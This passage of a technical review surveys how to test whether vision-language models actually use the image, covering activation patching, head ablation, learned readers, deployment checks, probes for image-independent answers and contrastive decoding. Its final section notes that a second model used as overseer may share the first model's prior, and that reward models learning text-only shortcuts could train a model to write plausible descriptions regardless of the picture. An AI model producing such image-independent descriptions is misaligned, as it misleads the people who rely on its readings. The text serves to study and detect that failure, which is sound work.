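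More training isn't a reliable remedy. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions became less useful for identifying a text's historical period as training went on, even though reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims about the input and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but when the researchers used that reward throughout training, the text became vague. The reward could also strengthen the reader's prior, because a lucky guess about the input scores as well as a claim read from the vector.

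### A reader for image generators

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu extended activation oracles to a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in steps. The target was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the reader was based on Llama 3.1 8B. A small network condensed the target's image vectors into 64 vectors for the reader. They trained the reader on about 2.5 million questions and answers about finished pictures.

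The test had 3,000 questions that the generator's prompt answered and 3,000 about details the prompt didn't specify, such as the colour of a letter "A". The team took vectors after steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. At each of these steps, the reader outscored a VLM that saw the picture as it was at that step. It also outscored two versions of itself, one given no vectors and one given vectors from another picture, both of which scored low throughout.

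These controls show that the reader used the vectors, but not that it read every detail from them. At step 6, it could have recovered the prompt from the vectors and guessed the usual colour. Neither control rules this out, because removing or shuffling the vectors also takes away the prompt. Giving the reader only the prompt, in words, would test for it. But the prompt can't explain all of the reader's accuracy, because accuracy on the open details tended to rise in later steps while the prompt stayed the same.

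### Controls for image tokens

*Patchscopes* left images to future work, and a search of arXiv found no reader trained on a VLM's image tokens. One may exist, but these four controls all appear to be untried in that setting:

| What the reader receives | What the comparison would expose | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| No vectors | Answers that follow from the question and the reader's training | Diffusion model |
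| Vectors from another image | Answers that don't depend on which picture the target saw | Diffusion model |
| A plain caption instead of vectors | Details the reader adds once it knows the scene | Text models, using the input text |
| Vectors from an encoder known to miss a detail, with a reader trained on that encoder | Details the reader supplies although the encoder didn't | None; text models have only a test across model families |

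The evaluator can give the reader vectors from another image. A random photograph would show only whether the reader uses the picture at all. To test whether it distinguishes the birds, the evaluator can use an image of the same pirate with a parrot in place of the original bird. If the reader writes "parrot" for both images, the evaluator still needs a probe to find out whether the target's vectors distinguish the birds.

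One test gives the reader a caption instead of the vectors. The caption should describe the scene but omit the detail in question, as in "a pirate on a ship with a bird on his shoulder". If the reader answers "parrot" from this caption but "eagle" from the vectors, it must have got "eagle" from the vectors. If it answers "parrot" from both, its answer isn't evidence of what the vectors contain.

In Krojer's lens readings, printed words appeared with the CLIP encoder but not with DINOv2. An evaluator could train a reader on each encoder, using the same language model and captions. If the DINOv2 reader also outputs the words on a shop sign, it may be guessing them from the shopfront. The evaluator should first use a probe to confirm that DINOv2's vectors lack the words, since a lens can miss them.

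Li's knowledge-mismatch test could work for images too. Shahgir and colleagues taught a VLM to name squiggles, and a reader built from an untaught copy would not have learned those names. If this reader named a squiggle correctly from the taught model's vectors, the name would have to come from them. Ordinary words such as "cup" would make better names than random strings, because a reader may be unable to produce a word it was not trained on.

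## Changing internal states to see what the answer depends on

To find out whether an answer depends on the evidence found with a probe, lens or reader, an evaluator has to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

Vankadaru and DuTell found a case where evidence in the vectors had almost no effect on the answer. In three LLaVA models, they fitted a direction that distinguished conflicts where the answer followed the image from those where it followed the prior. Adding this direction to the image tokens moved the margin by 0.13 at most, while adding the direction that separates the two answer words in the language head moved it by 2.0 to 2.6. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports a similar gap for whole layers. The middle layers of three models contained answers that the models did not give, but patching those layers had too little effect to show that the output depended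 on them. A finer-grained method might still find a causal link, according to the paper.

### One patched run

For the pirate with the eagle, activation patching (swapping vectors between runs) works like this:

1. Run the model on the colour picture and record the margin. Suppose it is +2.0, so the model answers "eagle".
2. Run the model on a greyscale copy and save its vectors. Suppose the margin is −1.0, so the answer is now "parrot".
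3. Run the colour picture again, but in layers 20 to 23 overwrite the vectors at the image positions with those from the greyscale run. Suppose the margin is now +0.65.
4. Divide the drop this caused by the full drop: (2.0 − 0.65) ÷ (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.45. The swap reproduced 45% of the effect of greying.
5. Repeat at the answer position, the last one in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A margin of −0.13 there would mean 71%.

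The margins are invented, but the two percentages are real averages for LLaVA-1.5. They come from 144 conflicts on which greying moved the margin by at least 0.5:

| Layers overwritten | Image positions | Other prompt positions | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8–11 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 12–15 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 16–19 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 20–23 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
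| 24–27 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 28–31 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The top and bottom rows had to come out this way. Overwriting the image positions in the first layers amounts to showing the model the grey picture, and overwriting the answer position in the last layers replaces what the language head reads. The image and answer columns therefore have to cross somewhere, and the finding is where they do. (The middle rows add up to more than 1 because the same evidence is available at several positions while the model is moving it.)

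The crossing depth is the point where the answer position starts to matter more than the image positions. Across Vankadaru and DuTell's eleven models, it ranged from 53% of the way through the layers in Llama 3.2 Vision to 74% in Fuyu. For LLaVA-1.5 it was 58%, or about 64% when they overwrote one layer at a time, so the exact figure depends on the method. Past this depth, the vector at the answer position often predicts the answer before the model gives it.

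The researchers repeated the test on pictures that agreed with the prior. In all nine models compared, the crossing fell in the same group of layers as before or the next one. This suggests that a model identifies an eagle on a pirate's shoulder by the same process as a parrot, so there may be no separate override mechanism to switch off. However, some comparisons used few pictures (19 for LLaVA-1.5).

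The crossing also helps explain a result in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026). Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues gave models a picture of, for example, a blue banana, and replaced the models' internal vectors with those from a run on a yellow one. Overwriting every position at one layer changed 60 to 84% of answers from the image's colour to the usual one. Overwriting only the last position changed 0 to 1%, probably because most of the evidence had not reached that position yet.

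The 60 to 84% is less informative than it looks, because replacing every vector makes the rest of the computation the same as for the yellow banana, for which "yellow" is the right answer. The breakdown by position is better evidence. Replacing only the vectors at image tokens produced 70 to 100% of these changes, while replacing those at text tokens changed at most 2% of answers.

### Removing the object's tokens

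An earlier and simpler test removes the evidence instead of swapping it. In 2024, Neo and colleagues replaced the image tokens that covered an object with an average image token, before the language model's first layer. They then counted how often a model that had identified the object no longer did:

| Identifications lost (%) | LLaVA-1.5, description | LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | LLaVA-Phi, description | LLaVA-Phi, yes or no |
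|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's tokens (about 13) | 33 | 15 | 47 | 28 |
| Object's tokens and their neighbours (about 33) | 72 | 51 | 83 | 86 |
| 40 tokens that a gradient method ranked highest | 49 | 36 | 61 | 27 |
| 40 random tokens | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The evidence was mostly in and around the object's own patches. Including the neighbouring patches made a big difference, as expected if the encoder passes information between patches.

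The unrounded percentages in the LLaVA-1.5 columns are all whole multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests they may be based on about 40 photographs rather than the 4,318 in the dataset. The LLaVA-Phi figures don't have this pattern, and they support the same conclusion. The team also kept only photographs in which the model stopped identifying the object once noise covered it. That excludes objects a model can infer from the scene, such as a glove on a baseball field.

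In a second test on LLaVA-1.5, the team left the tokens in place but stopped the answer position from drawing on the object's tokens and their neighbours. Performance on 100 questions fell by only a third, whereas replacing those tokens had made 87% of the correct answers wrong. Some of the evidence must therefore reach the answer through other positions.

### Heads that carry the image's answer

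Attention heads move information between positions, so they are the obvious candidates for carrying information about the eagle to the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell scored each head by how much its output at the answer position favoured the image's word over the prior's. They used half of the conflicts to pick the top 20 heads, then used mean ablation on the other half, replacing those heads' outputs with their averages.

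| Image-based answers reversed | Top 20 heads | Random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 25.2% | 0.7–6.5% |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 21.1% | 0–1.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.5% | 0–1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.3% | 1.8–2.4% |
| Idefics2 | 4.1% | 0–2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.8% | 0% |

Ablating the heads reversed 4 to 25% of image-based answers on seven of the eight architectures. Gemma 3 was the exception, but the scoring method may be the problem there, because choosing its heads by the estimated effect of removing them worked better than choosing them at random.

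Most image-based answers did not change, and the exact percentages depend on the test setup. An earlier version of the test on LLaVA-1.5 lowered the margin by about the same amount (0.95 against 0.88) but reversed only 1.3% of answers. It used different heads and pictures, and it counted reversals by the score of the whole answer rather than the first token alone.

The researchers also tried the opposite, tripling each head's deviation from its average. This corrected 12 to 33% of the conflicts in which the model had answered from its prior. On a second set of conflicts, though, amplifying the chosen heads worked better than amplifying random ones on only five of nine models, and it made too many correct answers wrong.

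In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) got larger effects by changing two groups of attention heads at once. In LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3, they found 20 heads that favoured the image's answer and 20 that favoured the prior's. They multiplied the first group's attention to the image by (1 − λ) and the second group's attention to the text by (1 + λ). LLaVA-NeXT normally favoured the prior's answer over the image's in 27% of conflicts. A positive λ raised this to 74%, while a negative λ lowered it only to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

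The two studies disagree about when models use these heads. Ortu and colleagues conclude that models use them only when image and prior conflict, because suppressing the heads' attention to the image left accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions unchanged. Vankadaru and DuTell found that ablating the heads they identified lowered the margin about as much without a conflict as with one. Vankadaru and DuTell's evidence seems stronger, because accuracy can stay the same while the margin shrinks, and answering "yes" or "no" may depend on different heads than answering "eagle".

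### Heads that carry the prior's answer

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, seem to report the reverse, that prior-based answers depend on a few heads. They showed five models objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object was "here" or what colour a strawberry is "usually". They kept the pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, and patched one head at a time between the two runs. Between 2.5 and 4.8% of heads stood out. Some of these promoted the switch from the colour in the picture to the usual colour, and setting their outputs to zero changed 68 to 96% of answers to the "usually" question and 0.8 to 7.5% of answers to the "here" question.

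The questions explain much of the difference. Answering what colour something usually is requires the prior, while answering a question about the pirate's shoulder doesn't. If the heads carry the effect of the word "usually", a model without them will report the colour in the image. The prior-based answers were also unstable before any heads were removed. When shown a blue strawberry and asked for the usual colour, the models gave it only 18 to 56% of the time.

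Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that part of the asymmetry may come from the prompts. They also identified heads by keeping the question the same and changing the picture. Ablating those heads changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the visual answers, a range that includes Vankadaru and DuTell's 4 to 25%. On WHOOPS, the original asymmetry was smaller (38 to 59% against 4 to 14%), with only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

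An evaluator might ask a model what is usual and find attention heads that seem to carry the prior. This doesn't show that the same heads cause the model to call an eagle a parrot when the question isn't about what is usual.

### Removing a subspace

The evidence is in the image tokens before the crossing, so Vankadaru and DuTell looked for the part of those vectors that holds it. In three LLaVA models, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, they took the 256 directions in which image tokens varied most across the conflict pictures. They then removed those directions from the image tokens at three layers:

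| | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image tokens' variance in the subspace | 93% | 71% | 98% |
| Image-based answers reversed | 36% | 42% | 34% |
| Prior-based answers reversed | 4.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Image-based answers reversed when an average replaces every image token | 47% | 55% | 40% |

Removing 256 random directions reversed almost nothing. But the chosen directions hold most of the variance, so removing them nearly deletes the picture at those layers, as the last row suggests. The researchers found no smaller subspace specific to the decision. The contrast between image-based and prior-based answers is unsurprising, because deleting the picture leaves the prior in place.

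The result held on four of the six other architectures that put image tokens in the sequence. It failed narrowly on Idefics2 and clearly on Gemma 3, where removing random directions reversed more image-based answers than removing the chosen ones. Counting other sizes and versions, it held on only five of eleven models.

The team also looked for a matching subspace for the prior, using vectors at the answer position in runs without images. Neutralising it reversed 21 to 33% of prior-based answers, while neutralising a subspace built from runs with images reversed 19 to 25%. The two subspaces overlapped heavily. By the answer position, the model seems to have combined image and prior in the same directions, so there is no obvious way to weaken one without the other.

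This was one of 19 tests whose criteria the researchers had set in advance. Two succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results, and the team could not complete three. The general claim that evidence moves from the image to the answer is better supported than any claim about which heads or directions are involved.

### Replacing one concept with another

Feucht and colleagues tested whether their verbalization lens, which turns image tokens into words, reads anything the model uses. They ran the lens backwards. If L is the lens's matrix and u is a word's vector in the language head, the direction for that word inside the model is v = L⁺u, where L⁺ is an approximate inverse that ignores L's weakest directions. They then edited the image token a at every image position and layer:

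λ = (a · v_old) ÷ ‖v_old‖²

a′ = a − λ v_old + αλ v_new

Here λ measures how much of the old concept the token contains, so tokens without it barely change. The factor α sets how strongly to add the new concept.

After the team replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with a reddish-brown finish resting on a plant stem, so the ant's colour had evidently survived the edit. When the team changed "tractor" to "revolver", the 8-billion-parameter version described a surreal revolver modified to look like a classic car, which accounted for the wheels and the driver. On 256 photographs, these edits worked better than the same edits made with the plain word vectors.

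The edits worked best with α above 1, and the published examples use 4 or 5. The team suggests that some evidence of the old object remains outside the direction it removed. The experiment therefore shows that the model responds to these directions, but not how much its original description depended on them. Subtracting "tractor" without adding anything would test that dependence more directly.

### Why removing is easier than restoring

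Part of the asymmetry is built into the tests, because by definition the prior wins a conflict once all the visual evidence is gone.

An intervention can restore the answer the image supports only if it strengthens the image's effect enough to outweigh the prior. In the earlier invented example, the picture moved the margin from −4.2 to −0.2. Making its effect 10% stronger would give −4.2 + 4.4 = +0.2, and the model would answer "eagle". If the picture had moved the margin by only 1.0, its effect would have to more than quadruple. If the encoder had mistaken the eagle for a parrot, amplifying the visual evidence would reinforce the error.

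Directing attention to the object has similarly mixed results. In the LLaVA models, it raised the margin on WHOOPS by 0.8 to 1.5. But it lowered the margin by 0.3 to 0.9 on questions about which of two objects is bigger, presumably because answering them also requires information about the other object. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added corrective vectors in early layers, accuracy rose by at most 3.8 points and fell in some configurations.

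The trade-off is clearest on NaturalBench's pairs of photographs with opposite answers. Vankadaru and DuTell injected a vector that pushed the model away from the answer it gave without a photograph:

| Change in accuracy (points) | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph contradicts the text-only answer | +2.9 | +13.6 | +13.5 |
| Photograph agrees with it | −2.9 | −11.8 | −10.6 |
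| Overall, as published | −0.6 | −1.7 | −1.0 |

The vector pushes the answer in the same direction for every photograph. If the text-only answer is "yes", a push towards "no" corrects some answers where "no" is right and introduces some errors where "yes" is right. Using the vector only where it helps would require identifying the photographs that contradict the text-only answer, and a model that could do that would not need the correction.

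The overall loss seems to come from testing on more agreeing items than conflicting ones. The researchers had set aside 400 conflicting items to tune the method, and the published totals match a remainder of 800 conflicting and 1,200 agreeing items. With equal numbers of each, the net change would be between zero and +1.5 points, which is still very little for an intervention that changes so many answers.

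### What can go wrong

Zeroing heads, tripling outputs or averaging tokens can produce internal vectors that no picture would. An answer may then change because the model is disrupted, not because it lost a particular piece of evidence. Comparing with changes to random heads or directions helps, but these often disturb the model less than the targeted changes do. Numerical errors can also be mistaken for effects of the intervention. Removing one direction from LLaVA-1.5 appeared to reverse 7% of image-based answers, and removing two appeared to reverse 13%, but some calculations had overflowed and were counted as reversals. At higher precision, the figures were 1.6% and 3.6%.

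Patching part of a vector can make an unused signal look important, an error called a **subspace illusion**. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for an eagle and −1 for a parrot, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the answer, but is 0 for both birds. An evaluator patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), replacing the eagle's component with the parrot's. This changes the eagle's vector from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The answer may then change because the second number is no longer 0, a change neither picture would have caused. Patching the whole vector avoids this because the model receives a state that a real picture produced.

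**The replacement image.** A greyscale eagle still has an eagle's shape. Vankadaru and DuTell therefore also took vectors from ViLP's pictures of the same scene with the expected object in it:

| | Crossing, greyscale copy | Crossing, expected object | Largest share via other prompt positions, greyscale | Largest share, expected object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
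| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Fuyu | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Emu3 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The crossing came later in every model, and the models' order changed, with Llama 3.2 moving from first to fifth of eight architectures. Crossing depth is clearly not a fixed property of a model, though the replacement image may not be the only cause of the change, because the two columns also use different datasets and prompts.

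The best replacement changes only the fact in question and keeps the picture natural. For questions about left and right, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses mirror images and keeps only pairs where the model answers correctly for both images. For the pirate, the closest equivalent is the same picture with a parrot instead of the eagle.

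## Deciding in deployment whether a description can be trusted

Most of the tests described so far require either a known right answer or access to the model's vectors. People who rely on a VLM's description of a scan, a camera feed or a screen usually have neither. They can still learn a lot by changing the input and seeing whether the description changes.

### Five checks, cheapest first

| Check | What a pass means | What a failure means |
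|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm outside the model that the right image arrived at a usable size | The model had something to read | Discard the description |
| 2. Run the prompt without the image and compare the answers | Sending a picture made a difference | The answer may come from the prior, or the scene may be ordinary |
| 3. Send another image of the same kind | The answer depends on which picture the model gets | The model may ignore the picture, or both pictures may call for the same answer |
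| 4. Blur or cover the region that the claim is about | The claim depends on that region | The claim probably comes from the rest of the scene or the prior |
| 5. Run a detector on the model's internal vectors | The detector found no warning sign | A person should look, but may well find nothing wrong |

A description can pass all five checks and still be false. For example, a model that mistakes the pirate's eagle for a hawk could pass them all, because it is using the picture.

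**Did the image arrive?** Asadi and colleagues' mirage rates show why this check shouldn't be left to the model. Ordinary software can check that the file opens, isn't a blank frame, and carries the right patient number or time. Many APIs also report input length, which should be clearly greater with an image than without one.

The patient number and time matter because models are bad at noticing a plausible wrong image, such as another patient's scan or an old screenshot. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse when the image didn't fit the question. Its mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same domain. (They count an answer as a mirage if it treats an unusable image as evidence.)

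Text size matters because the model's software may shrink the image. Scaling a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 896 reduces letters 12 pixels high to less than 3 pixels. A person looking at the original can read them, but the model has to guess.

**Does the answer change without the image?** One answer from each condition isn't enough, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A simple measure of the difference between the two distributions is

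D = ½ × Σ |P(y | q, I) − P(y | q)|

where the sum runs over all answers y. If a model answers "person" 10% of the time without the camera image and 45% with it, and "empty" otherwise, D is 0.35. Small samples make D noisy. With 20 runs per condition and two equally likely answers, D would average about 0.13 even if the image made no difference. Comparing two batches with the same image shows how much of D is noise.

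A low D can be weak evidence that the model is ignoring the image, because an ordinary scene, such as an empty corridor or a normal chest X-ray, can also produce one. Suppose a corridor is empty 95% of the time, and the model always answers "empty" without an image. A model that reads the corridor perfectly will agree with its no-image answer 95% of the time, and one that ignores the camera will agree every time. Agreement therefore raises the odds that the model is ignoring the camera by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

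Disagreement is more informative, but any other picture might have caused it too. If the model replies that it has no image, this check shows that the model can detect that the image is missing but reveals nothing about its prior.

**Does the description change with another image?** The best substitute is a similar image with a correct answer known to be different. If the model has described the corridor as empty, someone can walk past the camera. If the model still answers "empty", its earlier answers deserve little trust. A random photograph from elsewhere is a much easier test for the model to pass.

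**Does the decisive region matter?** Vankadaru and DuTell's object edits suggest testing this by covering or blurring the region. Cropping the image to that region also works on commercial models whose only visible output is text. When Vankadaru and DuTell cropped conflict images to the object that contradicted the prior, three commercial models kept the answer supported by the image 83 to 91% of the time, compared with 30 to 51% for a random crop of the same size.

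A model that reports a shadow on a lung should therefore stop reporting it when someone covers the shadow, and should usually still report it when the image is cropped to the shadow. If the model still says "yes" with the shadow covered, its answer may come from the surroundings, as with the baseball glove. This check requires knowing where to look. If the model has to point out the region itself, it may point to where shadows usually are.

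### A heart-scan system that runs the checks itself

The companion study to *Mirage* builds some of these checks into a product. O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *MARCUS*, present a system with one VLM each for heart tracings, ultrasound and MRI, and a coordinating program that sends questions to them and combines their answers. The project's software documentation, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), describes three steps:

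1. Rephrase the question three times and compare the answers.
2. Ask it again without the image, and flag the answer if the model is about as confident as before.
3. Compute a confidence score from the agreement between rephrasings and the difference the image made. If the score is low, refuse or add a warning.

The documentation reports a mirage rate of 0% for the system, about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. Asadi and colleagues add that the three VLMs on their own produce mirages at rates comparable to those of leading models, and that the checks preserved diagnostic accuracy.

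The zero is weaker evidence if the test leaves out the image, because steps 1 and 2 then send the model essentially the same input. The answers should match, and the system should raise a flag almost by design. This is useful protection against failed uploads, but the test doesn't show how well the system detects a model that received a scan and ignored it. It also doesn't show how often the system flags a correct reading of a normal heart, and the documentation gives no false-alarm rate.

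### Detectors that read internal vectors

An operator with access to the weights can train a probe to recognise answers that aren't based on the image. Labelling the training data is difficult because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) instead based the labels on how the model responded without the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage if it responded that it couldn't see anything. They left out the cases in between.

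To keep a probe from simply learning the topic, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image but different labels. They report stable results for two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. These are the accuracies for Qwen on vectors from the main sequence of layers, with probes trained on such pairs (guessing would score 50%):

| Accuracy (%) | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
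|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Linear probe on the difference between runs with and without the image | 96.0 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Classifier that reads only the response text | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

Part of the high accuracy in the second row probably comes from the setup, because the no-image run supplies half of the probe's input and also determines the label. An operator who has to run the model without the image anyway could compare that output directly with the original description.

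The first row is the more realistic guide, and results are worse outside the matched pairs. After training on all labelled examples, the text classifier beat the ordinary linear probe on every benchmark for both models. Real requests don't come in matched pairs, so an operator should check whether a probe adds anything to a simple text classifier.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also argue that mirages are two different failures. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the wording without using visual content. In the other, a spurious image, the model builds false visual content internally and answers as if it were seeing it. Removing textual clues from benchmarks would help only with the first.

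Their evidence is that mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, where a model judged 98% of the questions that produced mirages to need the image, against 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question itself helps:

PHI = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, PHI averaged −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so on VQA-RAD the questions gave nothing away.

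This is weak evidence for an internal false image, because the three benchmarks differ in many other ways. Training separate probes on questions that did and didn't need the image also failed to improve the probes. They generally worked best on vectors from the response text, where one would not expect to find an internal image. The paper's abstract presents the split as a finding, but its conclusion calls it a hypothesis that still needs to be tested with activation patching or similar interventions. Both failures call for the same response from someone deciding whether to trust a description.

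### Reading the answer halfway through

Vankadaru and DuTell's mid-depth readout needs no training. It applies the logit lens to the answer position partway through the language model and calculates the margin there. The AUROC shows how well this early margin separates conflicts the image wins from those the prior wins:

| AUROC | 62.5% of the way through | 75% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
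| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Idefics2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Emu3 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Fuyu | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The readout tends to be weaker in models where the evidence reaches the answer position late. In Qwen2.5-VL that happens 73% of the way through, so a readout at 75% may come too early. But Fuyu scores 0.72 even though the evidence arrives just as late, so timing doesn't fully explain the weaker readouts.

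On NaturalBench's ordinary photographs, the readout scored 0.88 to 0.98 for the three LLaVA models after the researchers corrected for a bias towards "yes" or "no".

These scores show how well the readout predicts the model's answer, not how well it detects a bad one, and an operator can already see the answer in the output. The readout also needs both candidate answers in advance. An operator can get the prior's answer by running the model without the image, but wouldn't need the model if they already knew the answer the image supports. A detector would be more useful if it flagged cases where "eagle" scores well in the middle layers but the model still answers "parrot", which the published scores don't measure.

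### What 230 flags are worth

Suppose a service produces 1,000 descriptions, and 50 of them come from the prior instead of the picture. A detector catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 950. It raises 40 + 190 = 230 flags, of which only 40 are right. These figures are invented, as are the next row's:

| Detector | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Missed |
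|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 20% false alarms | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 |
| 80% detection, 5% false alarms | 40 | 48 | 46% | 10 |
| 72% detection, 28% false alarms | 36 | 266 | 12% | 14 |

The last row roughly shows what the linear probe's 72% accuracy on VQA-RAD would mean here if it made errors equally often in both directions. Researchers often test detectors on sets that are half positive, where 72% accuracy looks much better than it would in deployment.

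The first detector is still worth having if checking a flag takes little time. A person who checks the 230 flagged descriptions instead of all 1,000 finds 40 of the 50 bad ones, and only 1.3% of the unflagged descriptions are bad. But after a few dozen false alarms, people may start dismissing the flags.

Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. Two detectors as accurate as the first would then agree on 70 flags, 32 of them correct. But the errors of checks 2 and 3 aren't independent, because an ordinary scene can make both fail.

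### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues compared detectors with other ways of handling blank or wrong images. The stock Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages on 44.7% of such images in this test.

| | Mirages on blank or wrong images | Usable images declined |
|---|---|---|
| Separate image-text model (SigLIP) as a gate | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Probe on the model's vectors | 5.4% | 38.2% |
| Model trained to decline | 6.0% | 29.2% |
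| Instruction to decline if unsure | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Asking first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |

Every option rejects at least a quarter of the usable images. On usable images, the trained model answered 45.4% correctly, compared with 38.4% for the SigLIP detector and 40.2% for the probe, because a detector can only discard answers. The stock model, without any of these checks, answered 55.2% correctly. The SigLIP detector is probably the most practical option for a commercial model, since it needs only the image and the question.

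Across four training runs that differed only in the random seed, the share of usable images that the model declined ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% on the main test. An operator would therefore have to measure this share for the exact model in use.

Fine-tuning a VLM on your own scans or screenshots could make mirages more common. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' control experiments, training only on ordinary examples with the correct image raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, because the model learned that there is always an answer. Adding refusals to unanswerable questions about correct images still left the rate at 77.3%. Training the model to decline the same questions when they were paired with blank and wrong images did work.

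### Correcting answers automatically

Contrastive decoding tries to remove the prior's influence while the model is writing, so that nobody has to review a flag. The model scores each possible next word w twice, once with the image I and once with a damaged version I′:

new score(w) = (1 + α) × score(w | I, q) − α × score(w | I′, q)

The damaged version may be a noisy image or no image at all, and α, often 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Words that score well even without a usable image become less likely relative to other words.

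Contrastive decoding favours whichever answer the image helped more, even if the other is right. In the earlier invented example, the margin between "eagle" and "parrot" was −4.2 without the picture and −0.2 with it. Setting α to 1 gives 2 × (−0.2) − (−4.2) = +3.8, so the model now correctly answers "eagle". If the picture were instead a blurry one of a parrot that left the margin at −2.0, the formula would give 2 × (−2.0) − (−4.2) = +0.2, and the model would wrongly answer "eagle".

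Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, tested four versions on questions about whether an object is in a picture:

| | "Yes" when the object is there | "Yes" when it isn't | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| SID (keeps only the least useful image tokens) | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| VCD (adds noise to the image) | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD (adds a misleading instruction) | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
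| AvisC (alters image tokens according to attention) | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

The brackets describe how each method produces the damaged run. Only AvisC improved on both kinds of question. SID had the best overall accuracy, but it made the model answer "yes" more often when the object was absent. Chen and colleagues attribute its gain to a bias towards "yes". That may be a bit harsh, since SID added almost five correct "yes" answers for each extra wrong one. The criticism fits VCD, because its overall accuracy barely changed.

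*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether contrastive decoding's correction pushes harder against wrong "yes" answers than right ones. Ranking answers by the size of the push separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.52 for VCD, 0.64 for ICD and 0.69 for SID. On average, SID pushed both groups towards "yes", but less strongly when the object was absent.

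The correction is unrelated to hallucination for VCD but weakly related to it for the other two, so the paper's summary is too strong in describing it as unrelated for all three.

For captions, Bendre and colleagues trace most of the improvement to a rule that usually accompanies the formula. The rule excludes any word far less probable than the most likely one, so the model picks the top word more often. Replacing the correction with random noise of similar size gave results at least as good. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit by reducing the randomness in the model's output.

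Flagging seems a better choice than contrastive decoding for now. Both compare the model's output with and without a usable image, but flagging leaves the original answer in place for a person to check. Contrastive decoding can change right answers as well as wrong ones, without marking the change. Operators who use it should measure both columns of "yes" answers on their own images, because overall accuracy can hide a shift towards "yes".

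### When the overseer has the same fault

Few organisations can have people check every flag, so they may give the job to a second VLM. If both models expect parrots on pirates, their agreement is weak evidence. (A reader model that describes the first model's vectors brings a prior of its own too.)

Reward models, which score answers during training and so shape what the trained model learns to write, are a related case. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that multimodal reward models learn shortcuts from the text alone, which work well on data like the training data and badly on other data. The paper exposes these shortcuts by removing the images during training or testing. A reward model that relies on one could teach a VLM to write plausible descriptions regardless of the picture, although this is an inference the experiment did not test.

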